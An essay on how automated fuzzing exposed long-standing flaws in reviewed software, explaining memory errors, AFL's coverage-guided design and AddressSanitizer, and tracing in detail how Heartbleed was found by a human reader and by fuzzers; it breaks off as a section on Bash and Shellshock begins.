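# Old security flaws in reviewed software that automated fuzzing exposed

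## Code review, memory errors and how a fuzzer works

Fuzzing is a way of testing software in which a tool called a fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs and checks for signs of failure. Security engineers use it to find vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use to do harm. Fuzzing has exposed serious flaws, some of them years old, in widely used programs that skilled people had written, tested and reviewed. These cases are behind the often repeated claim that experts can read code for years and miss a flaw that a fuzzer finds in hours.

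The claim compares human review with automated fuzzing, and both sides of the comparison are easy to misjudge. Code can be open to readers for ten years without anyone reading the relevant forty lines carefully. A fuzzer's few hours of running time don't include the work of the person who prepared the program for it, and who sometimes already knew which code to target. Testing the claim requires some understanding of what the flaws look like, how reviewers work, and what a fuzzer can and cannot detect.

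### Memory errors

Programmers write source code in a language such as C, and a compiler translates it into instructions for the processor. Much of the software that handles web traffic, images and files is written in C or its descendant C++, and both languages leave managing memory largely to the programmer. To store a name, for example, a program reserves a buffer, which is a fixed-size block of memory, perhaps 50 bytes long. One byte holds one letter, or a number from 0 to 255. C does not check that the program stays inside the buffer.

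A buffer over-write happens when a program stores data past the end of a buffer. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) gives an example from `cb`, a tool that formats C code. A two-line loop reads characters into an array until it meets a particular closing character, without checking the array's length. The loop works on ordinary text, but a long enough run of characters continues into the memory beyond the array. That memory may hold other data or the address of the instruction the program will return to, and an attacker who chooses the characters can then take control. The worm that spread across the Internet in 1988 got in partly this way, through `gets()`, a C routine that reads a line of text without being given the buffer's size.

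A buffer over-read happens when a program reads past the end of a block of memory and treats what it finds there as part of the data. It may then send this extra data, which can include passwords and encryption keys, to a stranger. Unlike an overflow, an over-read doesn't change anything in memory, so the program usually keeps running normally. Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, was an over-read that caused no crash.

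Integer overflow is an arithmetic error that often leads to one of the other two. A 32-bit number can hold values up to 4,294,967,295. Suppose a file's stated item count is 1,073,741,825, and each item takes 4 bytes. The program calculates the total size with an ordinary multiplication, but the true answer, 4,294,967,300, is too large, so the result wraps round past zero to 4. The program then reserves 4 bytes and starts copying a billion items into them.

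### What a reviewer does

In code review, people read source code to judge it. Most large projects do this before accepting a change. The author submits the added and removed lines with a little of the surrounding text, and another developer reads them, asks questions, and accepts the change or sends it back. In an audit, which comes later, a specialist reads a whole component with attacks in mind, often for days or weeks.

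Memory errors are hard for both kinds of reader to spot because the mistake is an omission. No line in the `cb` loop is wrong, so to see the flaw, a reader has to ask what happens if the closing character never comes, and has to ask the same kind of question about every other loop. The buffer's size may be declared in another file, and a length may have passed through five functions on its way from the network. A reviewer reading a dozen changed lines won't see any of that without looking at the surrounding code.

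A reviewer understands what the program is for, and one who knows where a length check belongs can see that it is missing. Wheeler (2014) points out in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* that a code coverage tool, which reports the parts of a program that a set of tests has run, cannot detect missing code because it can only flag existing code that no test has run.

Testing doesn't require that understanding, but each test covers only one input. Wheeler calculates that a program that only adds two 64-bit numbers has 2<sup>128</sup> possible inputs, and that trying them all at 4 GHz, with five processor cycles per test, would take about 13.5 sextillion years. Testers therefore have to choose which inputs to try. Developers tend to choose correct ones, because users complain when those fail, while most attacks rely on input that no normal user would send. Fuzzing has improved mostly through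 better ways of choosing inputs.

### From line noise to AFL

The UNIX study began in 1988, when one of its three authors was logged in from home over a telephone line during a storm and the rain added stray characters to what he typed. The stray characters were no surprise, but the group did not expect them to crash standard programs. That autumn, Barton Miller of the University of Wisconsin–Madison put the problem on a list of projects for his graduate class, according to the university's *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability*.

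The resulting program, `fuzz`, produced streams of up to 100,000 random characters, with or without unprintable ones. Scripts fed these to 88 UNIX utilities on seven versions of the system. A utility failed if it crashed or hung, and passed otherwise, whatever its output. Miller and colleagues tested six of the versions broadly, and between 24 and 33 percent of the utilities failed on each. The failures included the two most popular text editors of the time. IBM's AIX had been through commercial product testing but did no better on this kind of error than the other versions. Miller and colleagues concluded that random input finds errors that traditional testing does not easily catch.

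*The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (Miller, Zhang and Heymann, 2020) reports that reviewers at software engineering venues were hostile to the original fuzzing paper, which was not published until 1990. *Fuzz Revisited* (Miller, Koski and colleagues, 1995) describes a second round of tests, in which every system that could be compared had noticeably improved, though failure rates were still significant. The 2020 study repeated the basic experiment on current systems. Random characters crashed or hung 9 of 74 utilities on Linux, 12 of 76 on MacOS and 15 of 78 on FreeBSD, and some of the bugs responsible had been in the code for years. This is decent evidence that simple errors survive in widely used software, but it is weak evidence about code review, because none of these studies recorded whether anyone had reviewed the faulty code.

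Most programs reject purely random input early. The 1995 study tested programs for the X Window System, a graphical display system whose parts exchange messages in a fixed format, and random bytes mostly exercised the code that checks the format. When the testers generated messages with valid fields, with mouse events inside real windows and a key release for every key press, they got deeper into the programs and found more bugs. This is the idea behind protocol-specific fuzzing, in which a person describes the format and the fuzzer produces inputs that are nearly right. It works well, but somebody has to write the description for each format, and the tests reflect that person's ideas about where trouble might be.

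A coverage-guided fuzzer records which parts of the program each input reaches and builds its next inputs from the ones that reached somewhere new. According to AFL++'s *Historical Notes*, the main inspiration for AFL was work by Tavis Ormandy in 2007, who used coverage to pick the best starting files from a large collection and then fuzzed those in the ordinary way. Jared DeMott presented a coverage-driven fuzzer the same year. Michal Zalewski also wrote one, called Bunny, which tried to work out how particular bits of the input affected the program's internal state. Zalewski gave it up because it was brittle, needed adjustments for every other target, and found little more than cruder tools did.

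Zalewski's next attempt, american fuzzy lop (AFL), appeared in 2013 and made the method popular from 2014. One of his goals was speed, because he reasoned that a technique that makes a fuzzer ten times more likely to find a bug but a hundred times slower is not worthwhile. AFL therefore does very little analysis per test. Zalewski lists well over a hundred programs and libraries in which it found notable bugs, including Firefox, OpenSSL, SQLite and several operating system kernels. AFL itself is now obsolete, but other developers maintain its successor, AFL++. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) counts AFL++ and a similar tool, libFuzzer, among the state of the art. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs such tools continuously on open-source projects.

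### AFL's loop

Before fuzzing a program with AFL, the tester recompiles it with AFL's version of the compiler, which inserts a few instructions at each branch point, where the program can go one way or another. Each branch point gets a random number. When the program reaches a branch point, the inserted code combines its number with that of the branch point reached just before it, and adds one to the counter at the resulting position in a table of 65,536 counters. A library does not run on its own, so the tester must also write a fuzz target, a small program that passes the fuzzer's input to the library. The fuzzer does not test code that the fuzz target never reaches.

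Because the position depends on both numbers, the table records steps from one point to the next. A run through points A, B, C, D, E and a run through A, B, D, C, E visit the same points but leave different marks. AFL++'s *Technical Details*, Zalewski's own description of the design, justifies this by arguing that vulnerabilities come more often from unexpected transitions than from reaching new code. The table is small enough to scan in microseconds, but its small size means that two different steps sometimes share a counter. This affects under 1 percent of steps in a program with 1,000 branches, 14 percent with 20,000 and 30 percent with 50,000.

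The person running AFL then supplies one or more seeds, which are starting inputs such as a small valid image file. AFL runs the program on a seed, trims the seed as far as it can without changing the program's behaviour, and records which counters increased. It groups the counts into ranges of 1, 2, 3, 4 to 7, 8 to 15, and so on up to 128 or more, and only a move to a different range counts as new behaviour. A block that runs twice instead of once is therefore new, but a loop that runs 48 times instead of 47 is not.

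AFL then mutates the seed by flipping bits in sequence, adding and subtracting small numbers, and inserting values that often cause trouble, such as 0, 1 and the largest integer. After these ordered stages, it makes random changes, applying several to the same input and splicing together pieces of different inputs. It runs the program on every mutated input. If a run produces a step never seen before, or moves a known step into a new band, AFL adds the input to its queue. Otherwise it discards the input. It then takes the next input from the queue and repeats the process until somebody stops it. For most targets, the queue grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 inputs.

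AFL's important design choice is to keep every input that produces new coverage. DeMott's fuzzer had tried to evolve a single input with the highest possible coverage, but in Zalewski's tests that approach did hardly better than blind fuzzing. AFL's queue can instead hold inputs that exercise quite separate parts of a file format. The technical description includes a trial on GNU `patch`, a program that reads a file of edits and applies them to other files. The seed was a dummy text file that looked nothing like valid input.

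| How the fuzzer chose inputs to build on | Blocks of code reached | Steps reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seed alone, no fuzzing | 156 | 163 |
| Blind fuzzing, long run | 228 | 265 |
| Keep inputs that reach a new block | 855 | 1,130 |
| Keep inputs that make a new step | 1,452 | 2,070 |
| AFL's rule (new steps and count bands) | 1,765 | 2,597 |

With AFL's rule, the fuzzer eventually built a working four-part file of edits from a meaningless text. In a more striking case, which Wheeler reports in a blog post, *Heartbleed found with american fuzzy lop (afl) and Address Sanitizer (ASan)* (2015), AFL started from the word "hello" and arrived at valid JPEG images. The advantage shrinks when the seed is good. In a second trial on `patch`, with a valid file of edits as the seed and only the simple sequential mutations switched on, blind fuzzing reached 1,101 blocks and AFL's rule reached 1,452.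 AFL found one crash and blind fuzzing found none. These are the author's own tests on one program, so the exact ratios don't mean much, but the direction is what one would expect from the arithmetic of guided search.

### A check on four bytes

Suppose a program reaches flawed code only if its input contains one exact four-byte value, such as the marker that opens a certain type of file. Four bytes have 2<sup>32</sup> possible values, about 4.3 billion. A fuzzer that tries values at random needs that many attempts on average, which takes 16 and a half days at 3,000 tests a second. The chance of finding the value within that many attempts is only about 63 percent.

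If the program instead compares one byte at a time and stops at the first mismatch, the fuzzer needs 256 tries on average to get the first byte right, assuming that each mutation changes the correct byte. A match takes the program down a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps that input and builds on it. Each of the other three bytes takes another 256 tries, for a total of 1,024, or about a third of a second. The tries for each byte add up rather than multiply as they do in blind search. With an eight-byte value, guided search would need 2,048 tries, while blind search at the same speed would take some 195 million years.

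A real fuzzer has no information about which byte to change. The SWEN90006 course notes *Code Coverage-Guided Fuzzing* work through a similar example, in which the fuzzer picks one of four bytes at random and gives it a random value. The chance of setting a given byte correctly is 1 in 1,024 per try, so success is more likely than not after about 700 tries, and getting all four bytes right takes thousands. If the four bytes are in a 1,000-byte file, it takes about a million tries, or just under six minutes, provided the fuzzer always works from its latest success. Zalewski therefore advises, in *american fuzzy lop*, keeping seeds under 1 kB.

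This works only if the program takes a different path when part of the value is right. Compilers usually turn a four-byte check into a single comparison, so a value with three correct bytes takes the same path as any other wrong value, and the guided fuzzer is back to 4.3 billion tries. *Circumventing Fuzzing Roadblocks with Compiler Transformations* (2016) announced laf-intel, a compiler add-on that automatically splits such comparisons into one-byte steps. Fioraldi (2019), in *Compare coverage for AFL++ QEMU*, got a similar effect for programs without available source code by logging how many bytes of a comparison matched. In a run of almost 15 hours on the image library libpng, this doubled the size of the queue. Fioraldi warns that on other targets it may make no difference or slow fuzzing down, and it is off by default.

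Checksums are harder for a fuzzer to get past. A checksum is a number that a program computes from the rest of the file to detect damage, so almost any mutation makes the stored number wrong, and the program rejects the file before running the code the fuzzer is meant to test. Splitting the comparison helps little, since the correct checksum changes with every mutation. Zalewski advises commenting out the check during the test or writing a small extra program that corrects the checksum in each input. Encryption and compression cause the same problem and require similar manual work. Someone who has read the code has to do this work, and it is not counted in the fuzzer's running time.

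### Failures that give no signal

Besides reaching a faulty line, the tester needs an oracle, a signal that an input has caused a failure. In ordinary testing, a developer works out the right answer for each input and compares it with the program's output. Nobody can do that for a billion inputs, so fuzzing uses a much cruder oracle, usually still the one Miller chose, which is whether the program crashes or hangs. AFL treats a run as a crash if the operating system kills the process, for instance for accessing memory that does not belong to it, as a hang if the run exceeds its time limit, and as a pass otherwise.

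Whether a mistake causes a crash can depend on the machine. Several of the UNIX utilities had a bug that made them follow a null pointer, an address of zero that stands for "no data here". The program crashed immediately on a Sun 4, but on a VAX it read whatever was at address zero and kept running. Over-reads are especially unlikely to cause a crash, because the bytes just past a buffer nearly always belong to the same program and the operating system allows the read. Over-writes corrupt memory, which often leads to a crash eventually. Wheeler argues that this difference, more than any lack of inputs, is why typical fuzzers would not have found Heartbleed.

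AddressSanitizer is a compiler feature that makes a program stop as soon as it reads or writes memory it should not, which gives a fuzzer a clear signal of the error. *AddressSanitizer* (Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, 2012) describes how it works. The tool surrounds every buffer with forbidden strips of memory, called redzones. It also keeps a map in which each byte records how many of eight bytes of the program's memory the program may use. Before each read or write, code inserted by the compiler checks the map. For a 10-byte buffer, the first map entry allows all eight bytes and the next allows two. The program can read the tenth byte, but if it tries to read the eleventh, which is the third byte of the second group, it halts and reports the exact place. When the program releases a buffer, the tool marks all of it as forbidden and delays its reuse. This catches use-after-free errors,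 in which a program goes on using memory it has already released.

Google's engineers ran the Chromium browser with AddressSanitizer for ten months and found over 300 previously unknown bugs. Of these, 210 were use-after-free errors on the heap, the pool from which programs draw memory as they need it. Many of the bugs turned up during fuzzing, and some turned up when the engineers ran existing tests, which had been passing even though they executed faulty code.

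AddressSanitizer slows down the programs it checks. Serebryany and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 73 percent on a standard set of programs, with 3.4 times the memory use, while LLVM's current documentation, *AddressSanitizer*, gives a typical slowdown of 2x. The slowdown is greater in fuzzing than in ordinary use, because a fuzzer restarts the program thousands of times and AddressSanitizer makes every start slower. Ba and Duck (2022), in *Efficient Greybox Fuzzing to Detect Memory Errors*, put the factor at about 2.36, which would cut the example's 3,000 tests a second to about 1,270. Their redesigned checker reduces the factor to between 1.14 and 1.27. Another option is to run the slow checks on only some of the inputs. AFL++ can now do this with a technique called SAND, which *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* (2026) adapts for programs on graphics processors.

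AddressSanitizer still misses some memory errors. If a program reads so far beyond a buffer that it skips the redzone and lands inside another valid buffer, the tool doesn't detect the error. It can also miss a use-after-free if the program has allocated and freed so much memory in the meantime that the old block has been reused. And it checks only code recompiled with it, so it mostly can't detect errors inside a prebuilt system library.

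*Hyperfuzzing* (2023) lists related tools that come with the LLVM compiler and catch other errors. One detects the use of memory that the program never filled, another detects clashes between parallel threads, and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer detects operations to which the C language assigns no meaning, such as integer overflow. In C, however, overflow is undefined only for signed numbers, which can be negative. Unsigned numbers wrap round legally, and programmers commonly use them for sizes. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer would therefore not report the multiplication that turned four billion into 4 unless the tester switched on a separate check, which also flags a lot of harmless arithmetic.

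A program can also give a wrong answer without breaking any rule of memory or language. A compression library may return a file slightly different from the one it received, or an encryption routine may produce a wrong number. Fuzzing can find such errors if somebody writes a check, called an oracle, to detect them. Zalewski suggests making the program abort when two arithmetic libraries give different results for the same input, or when compressing and then decompressing a file does not reproduce the original. These checks take little time to write and have found interesting bugs, but they need a second implementation or a property that must always hold.

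A missing permission check causes neither a crash nor a memory error. If the developers of a file server forgot to check whether a user may open a given file, every request would succeed, and a fuzzer could run the faulty code a billion times without recording a failure. Wheeler describes a similar flaw, found in Apple's iOS in 2014, that made it accept certain invalid certificates, the documents by which a website proves its identity. Accepting a certificate is normal behavior for this code, so testing catches the error only if someone specifies that these certificates must fail and then tries one. A reviewer who knows the rule can find the flaw by looking for the place where the code enforces it.

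## Heartbleed, found by a reader and by a fuzzer

OpenSSL is a free library that web servers use to encrypt their connections with TLS, the protocol behind "https" web addresses. In April 2014 its developers fixed Heartbleed, a flaw that let anyone on the Internet read pieces of a server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys, without logging in. Roughly 600,000 servers had the flaw, according to Synopsys' *Diary of a Heartbleed* (2017). Wheeler links it to a breach at Community Health Systems, an American hospital company, that affected about 4.5 million patients.

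A Google engineer reading the source code found Heartbleed about two weeks before a fuzzer did. Yet Heartbleed is a standard example of a flaw that people overlooked and a fuzzer caught. Vamosi, in *Hunting The Next Heartbleed*, introduces it as a flaw that nobody knew about for two years "until fuzz testing exposed it".

### A length that nobody checked

TLS's heartbeat extension lets each side of a quiet connection check whether the other is still there. One side sends a request containing arbitrary bytes, called the payload, and the other sends the same bytes back. A request consists of one byte for the message type, two bytes for the payload's length, the payload itself, and at least 16 bytes of padding. A request with a one-byte payload is therefore at least 20 bytes long.

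The two length bytes can hold any number up to 65,535, whatever the payload's real size. *Dealing with Code That Is Opaque to Static Analysis* (Miller, Kupsch and colleagues, 2016) goes through OpenSSL's handling of a request line by line. The code read the stated length, reserved a buffer for a reply of that size, and copied that many bytes into it, starting from the first byte of the payload. If a 20-byte request gave its payload length as 65,535 bytes, the server copied the single byte of actual payload, the 16 bytes of padding and the next 65,518 bytes of its own memory, and sent them all back. An attacker could repeat the request as often as he liked and collect whatever was in that memory each time.

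The heartbeat standard requires the receiver to silently discard a request if its stated length is too large, as Sass (2015) points out in *The Role of Static Analysis in Heartbleed*. The developers fixed the flaw with a few lines of code that add 19 bytes to the stated length and drop the request if the sum exceeds the size of the message that arrived. In the example, the sum is 65,554 bytes and the message is 20 bytes long.

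In the listing that Miller and colleagues print, the function with the faulty copy passes the message's actual size to another routine 18 lines earlier. A reader who asked whether the stated length was true could have seen on one screen that the check was missing and which two values it should compare.

### Mehta's reading and Codenomicon's test

Robin Seggelmann, a German graduate student and unpaid volunteer, wrote the heartbeat code. He was an author of the standard, so he knew the rule that his code failed to apply. He later told a newspaper that he "missed validating a variable containing a length". Stephen Henson, a British consultant on the OpenSSL team, reviewed and accepted the change. It entered the code a minute before midnight, German time, on 31 December 2011. OpenSSL 1.0.1, the first release to include it, came out on 14 March 2012 with heartbeats switched on by default. The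 flaw stayed in the code for 828 days, until the fix on 7 April 2014.

Neel Mehta, of Google's security team, found Heartbleed around 21 March 2014 and reported it to OpenSSL on 1 April (Schneier, *The Human Side of Heartbleed*, 2014). He did not talk about it publicly for six months, and gave his first interview to the podcast *Risky Business* (Gray and Boileau, *Neel Mehta on Heartbleed, Shellshock*). He said he had been doing "laborious auditing of OpenSSL", going through its TLS code line by line. Kogonuso's *How Google engineer Neel Mehta uncovered the Heartbleed security bug* (2014) also reports that he looked because other people had just found serious flaws in two similar libraries, Apple's in February and GnuTLS in March, and he wanted to know what state the rest were in.

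Sovanto, who worked at Finland's national cyber security centre, writes in *Heartbleed* (2014) that Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found the flaw on 3 April. Other accounts give 2 April, probably because it was still the previous evening in California. Codenomicon sold a protocol-specific fuzzer called Defensics, which already covered TLS. The company's engineers were adding a feature called Safeguard, which examined the server's replies as well as watching for crashes.

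The company described to Wheeler how Safeguard works. Before a test run, the tool measures the ratio of reply size to request size for valid requests. It then calculates the same ratio for each malformed request. If the ratio is suspiciously high, it checks the reply for recognisable text and unusual patterns of randomness, which might indicate leaked memory. Heartbleed triggered a warning for the size of the reply and then an alarm for its contents.

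Antti Karjalainen, one of the engineers, noticed the problem after adding heartbeat messages to the fuzzer. One reply was "unusually large", he told Business Insider (*How A Group Of Engineers Uncovered The Biggest Bug The Internet Has*). He and his colleague Riku Hietamäki wrote a second test that asked for a chosen amount of data, and the server returned that much of its memory. That evening Sovanto's group reproduced the attack at about 22:15, obtained login details at 23:42, and had part of a private key by 02:45. An attacker who has a server's private key can impersonate the server.

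The engineers used the latest versions of OpenSSL and GnuTLS to try out their new feature, and had not set out to audit OpenSSL. The company had found flaws in these libraries with its fuzzer in earlier years. This time the heartbeat messages and the check on replies were new, and people had written both. Zalewski (2015), in *Hanno Boeck found Heartbleed using afl + ASan!*, credits protocol-specific fuzzers with most of the serious bugs of the time, but thinks that this particular form of detection "feels a bit more like a lucky coincidence". Rauli Kaksonen, who was at Codenomicon when it made the discovery, told Vamosi that he expects clever individuals to keep finding the new categories of vulnerability.

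The company's chief executive, David Chartier, gave a different explanation in International Business Times' *Heartbleed Bug*. He said the flaw lasted two years because testing encryption software by hand takes so much work. Mehta had already done that work by hand, and Codenomicon sold tools to automate it.

Two groups found a two-year-old flaw within a fortnight. Sovanto attributes the timing to the recent flaws in Apple's library and GnuTLS, which had drawn researchers to the area. That explanation fits Mehta's account but fits Codenomicon's less well, because the idea for Safeguard came from a flaw in signature checking that dated from 2012. The coincidence brought the announcement forward. The Finnish centre sent OpenSSL a detailed report on the evening of 7 April, and the developers, who already had Mehta's report and suspected a leak, published the fix less than three hours later.

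### Why other tools had missed it

Many companies and volunteers were already running automatic tools on OpenSSL. The company Coverity had scanned it free of charge since February 2006 with its static analyser, a program that examines source code for likely errors without running it. Miller and colleagues ran several static analysers on the vulnerable code, and none found the flaw.

These tools look for errors like Heartbleed by taint analysis. The analyser marks data from outside the program as tainted, follows it through the code, and gives a warning if the program uses it as a size without checking it first. Carvalho, DeMott and colleagues (2014), in *Heartbleed 101*, summarise four reasons, which James Kupsch and Barton Miller had identified, why this failed on OpenSSL:

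- A pointer, the address of a piece of data, does not include the size of that data, and the heartbeat function reached its message through several pointers in a row.
- OpenSSL kept old buffers and reused them, so no direct path led from the place where the program reserved a buffer to the place where it misused it.
- The message filled only part of its buffer, so an analyser that knew the buffer's size still did not know where the message ended.
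- The program had decrypted and verified the message before using it, and to an analyser these steps look much like validation.

Analysers that report every doubtful line are not much use either, because developers stop reading the warnings. Sass suggests keeping false alarms below 20 percent. Coverity could have warned about every copy whose length it could not trace, but most of those warnings would have been wrong.

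After the disclosure, Coverity's engineers found an indirect way to detect the flaw. Network protocols send the most significant byte of a number first, while most processors store the least significant byte first, so programs have to swap the bytes of numbers they receive from a network. Coverity's new rule treats a swapped number as tainted. Wheeler considers this clever but narrow. Klocwork's analyser could find the flaw if it was first given extra information about OpenSSL. GrammaTech's *Finding Heartbleed with CodeSonar* records that the company's tool missed the flaw when an engineer tried it on the day of the news. The tool could find the flaw only with a slow form of analysis switched on for the right part of the code. Wheeler does not count that as a success, because nobody knew beforehand which part that was.

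Wheeler knows of one static analyser, CQual++, that could have found Heartbleed in advance without special configuration. His evidence is a message from an unnamed user at a government laboratory, who tried it after the disclosure and found it rather difficult to run. Kupsch and Miller did not overstate their findings. They described Heartbleed as "one bug in one program" whose structure made it particularly hard to find, in a passage quoted in InformationWeek's *Homeland Security Funds Software Security Initiative*.

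Ordinary tests missed the flaw because they used correct requests, which OpenSSL answered correctly. Testing OpenSSL against other TLS software did not help, since the other programs also sent correct requests. Wheeler argues that a systematic set of tests with invalid input would have found Heartbleed immediately. The standard already said that a request with too large a length should get no reply, so a test would only have needed to send such a request and check that none came.

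Most fuzzers send invalid input, but to notice an over-read they would have needed a better way of detecting errors than watching for a crash. Carvalho and colleagues think it quite possible that somebody had fuzzed the vulnerable code and found nothing, since people rarely report unsuccessful attempts. Some fuzzers also kept the message length correct, when only an incorrect length would trigger the bug. Sulley, a popular fuzzer at the time, calculated the length of each message automatically and left it accurate by default.

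AddressSanitizer, available since 2012, was a better oracle. In July 2014 Christopher Celi, of the US standards agency NIST, compiled a vulnerable version of OpenSSL with it and sent the program two heartbeat requests. The program handled the normal request without trouble, but the malicious one stopped it at once, and AddressSanitizer reported an invalid read of 65,535 bytes. Valgrind, an older and slower memory checker, also detected the error. Anyone who had sent one such malicious request to a server running under either tool could have found the flaw.

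### The dispute about OpenSSL's memory

In the first weeks after the disclosure, many people believed that OpenSSL's own memory management had hidden the flaw from such tools. Theo de Raadt, the leader of the OpenBSD operating system project, wrote that OpenSSL had "exploit mitigation countermeasures", and the phrase spread widely. Kupsch and Miller were more specific in a paper of 22 April, writing that OpenSSL asked the system for large blocks of memory and divided them into smaller pieces itself. AddressSanitizer would then have placed its forbidden strips only around the large blocks, and would have missed a read that ran from one piece into the next. Wheeler repeated this in early versions of his essay and concluded that fuzzing would probably not have found Heartbleed even with a memory checker.

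This explanation was wrong. Wheeler and another researcher, Chris Rohlf, each examined the code and found that OpenSSL did not divide blocks in this way. It kept a list of released buffers for reuse, but requested each new buffer from the system in the ordinary way. Kupsch and Miller corrected their paper in May. The reuse of old buffers could still hide other errors, such as use-after-free, because a checker does not detect that the program has finished with a buffer.

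Wheeler takes the confusion as evidence that OpenSSL's memory system was too complex. The confusion also shows that experts can misread code, since specialists published a mistaken account of what this code did even while it was being widely discussed. Other people corrected them by reading it more carefully, and an experiment a year later confirmed the correction.

### Boeck's reconstruction

The claim that a fuzzer can find Heartbleed in a few hours comes from Hanno Boeck's experiment. Boeck, a German journalist who also ran a project to fuzz free software, wanted to know whether AFL could find the flaw without any information about heartbeats. *How Heartbleed could've been found* (Boeck, 2015), published on the first anniversary of the disclosure, describes the experiment.

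AFL could only supply input in files, while TLS runs over a network. Boeck therefore wrote a small program in which two copies of OpenSSL, one acting as client and the other as server, passed messages to each other in memory. The program saved each message of the opening handshake to a file, and could repeat the handshake with one message replaced by the contents of another file. AFL used the client's first message as its seed, mutated it repeatedly, and ran the program on each mutated version, which the server then tried to read.

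He compiled OpenSSL 1.0.1f, the last vulnerable version, with AFL's compiler and AddressSanitizer. He turned off AFL's memory limit because AddressSanitizer reserves terabytes of address space, and allowed five seconds per run because handshakes are slow for fuzzing. To save time, he used a 512-bit encryption key, which is far too short to be secure. After about six hours, AFL reported its first crash. AddressSanitizer's report showed an invalid read of 32,768 bytes in the function that processes heartbeats.

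The seed contained no heartbeat message. Wheeler had thought in his essay that a mutation-based fuzzer would probably need one, but AFL produced its own, probably through small changes. The first byte of a TLS message gives its type, which is 22 for a handshake and 24 for a heartbeat, so adding 2 to that byte sends the message to the heartbeat code. AFL keeps such an input because it reaches new code, and can then change it further. Flipping a single bit can set the two length bytes to 32,768, since that number has only the highest bit set. Blind fuzzing, which does not keep such inputs, would have had to make both changes at once.

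The stated length also had to be far too large for AddressSanitizer to catch the bug. The server had stored the message in a 17,736-byte buffer, and AddressSanitizer can't detect a read that stays inside a buffer. A request that claimed 5,000 bytes too many would have leaked old data from the same buffer undetected. This did not matter much to AFL, since almost three quarters of the possible lengths are large enough to run past the end, but a tester who tried only slightly wrong values could have missed the bug.

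Some of Boeck's precautions were unnecessary. He first compiled OpenSSL without its list of reusable buffers, because of the reports about its memory management, but AFL also found the flaw with the default settings. He also made the random number generator always produce ones so that every run would be identical, but this had no noticeable effect on how long the search took. Kostya Serebryany, one of AddressSanitizer's creators, wrote to Boeck that he had reproduced the result faster with his own fuzzer.

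Boeck tried to exclude hindsight by using only a setup that someone who didn't know about Heartbleed might have chosen. Zalewski, AFL's author, was pleased but doubtful. He wrote that people looking for a bug they already know about can hardly avoid unconsciously optimising for the expected result. He suggested asking whether anyone would have run the tool this way, on this code, before the discovery, and if so, why nobody had. Wheeler replied on the same mailing list that Boeck's method was general, because anyone testing a network protocol with a tool that writes files would have to build a similar wrapper, and people had done so before.

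Wheeler is right about the wrapper, I think most engineers would agree, but it was not the only choice that mattered.

Boeck also chose a vulnerable version of OpenSSL, targeted the network handshake, and used a checker that detects over-reads, and he knew there was something to find if he waited. He had recently fuzzed OpenSSL the more obvious way, through the files it reads, and found two flaws that another tester had already reported. That kind of test never reaches the heartbeat code. His new program had found nothing in the current version of OpenSSL by the time he wrote.

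Boeck also doubted that AFL could easily have found Heartbleed when Mehta and Codenomicon did. In early 2014 hardly anyone had heard of AFL, it did not support 64-bit programs without extra work, and his own attempt to combine an early version with AddressSanitizer had failed. The six-hour result therefore reflects the tools of 2015, and it excludes the time he spent writing the program and preparing OpenSSL.

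### How many people were reading

The only review of the heartbeat code on record is Henson's, before the change went in, so Heartbleed is weaker evidence against code review than it would be if many competent people had read the code and missed the error. Wheeler concludes that a single human reviewer was obviously not enough. Schneier writes that thousands of large companies used OpenSSL for free and that nobody took the time to review the code after its release. Mehta did eventually read it, but Schneier's description seems fair for the two years before that.

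OpenSSL had one full-time worker at the time. Carvalho and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that its typical budget was 2,000 dollars a year. It must have had other income, since Wheeler notes that the developers earned money from contract work and even turned some away. But contract customers seldom pay for a review of old code. After Heartbleed, the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a fund for important free software, began funding work on OpenSSL, and the project hired full-time staff.

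Heartbleed also revived an argument about free software. The programmer Eric Raymond had claimed in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Coding Horror's *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow* calls Heartbleed a turning point for this idea, and Datamation's *Does Heartbleed Disprove Open Source Is Safer* says the damage to free software's reputation was almost as devastating as the flaw itself.

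In a longer, more careful version of the claim, Raymond says that with enough testers and fellow developers, somebody will quickly characterise almost every problem and the fix will be obvious to someone. The second part held for Heartbleed, which took a few lines to fix. The first part depends on users noticing a problem and reporting it. Heartbleed caused no crashes or wrong results in normal use, so millions of users had nothing to report.

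In a discussion after the disclosure, which Wheeler quotes, Raymond put his confidence in testing, saying he had learned that conventional methods could come "pretty close to never-break" if developers pushed them hard enough. Wheeler agreed that large test suites are valuable but said they must include invalid input. Seggelmann told *The Guardian* that the discovery showed the value of publicly available code, according to Linux Today's *Heartbleed coder admits oversight but backs open source*. He had a point, because Mehta could read OpenSSL line by line only because it was public. But Codenomicon's method did not need the source code and would have worked on a closed product.

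The critics mainly reply that people don't necessarily read code just because they are allowed to. Carvalho and colleagues call it a misconception that "the community" protects open software, and stress that security testing takes directed effort under any licence. Defenders of Raymond can accept this and answer that OpenSSL never had enough eyeballs. But that answer fits every case if we judge whether there were enough readers by how long a flaw lasted. Testing Raymond's claim would require counting the readers before knowing the result, and nobody kept such a count for OpenSSL.

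Mehta's discovery suggests that the kind of reading matters as well as the number of readers. He was looking for security flaws and read every line, while Henson was deciding whether to accept a new feature. Wheeler proposes making ordinary review more like an audit, with a checklist that requires the reviewer to confirm that the code validates every field that comes from outside. A heartbeat request has very few fields, including the length. Wheeler thinks the checklist would probably have stopped Heartbleed, though he wrote the rule already knowing which field was the problem.

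## Bash and the flaws a fuzzer found after the Shellshock patch

Bash is a shell, a program that reads commands and runs them, and most Linux systems include it. In September 2014, Stéphane Chazelas reported a flaw in Bash, soon named Shellshock, that let strangers run commands of their choice on many web servers. He found it without using a fuzzer or reading Bash's source code. About two weeks later, Zalewski ran the fuzzer AFL on the same part of Bash and found another two serious flaws, while several experienced security researchers were also searching it.

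### How Bash imported functions

When one program starts another on a Unix-like system, it passes on a set of environment variables, which are named pieces of text. The variable `PATH`, for example, lists the folders where the system looks for programs. Bash also used these variables to pass on functions, which are named sequences of commands. If a user exported a function called `greet`, Bash created a variable called `greet` and stored the function's text in it, starting with `() {`.

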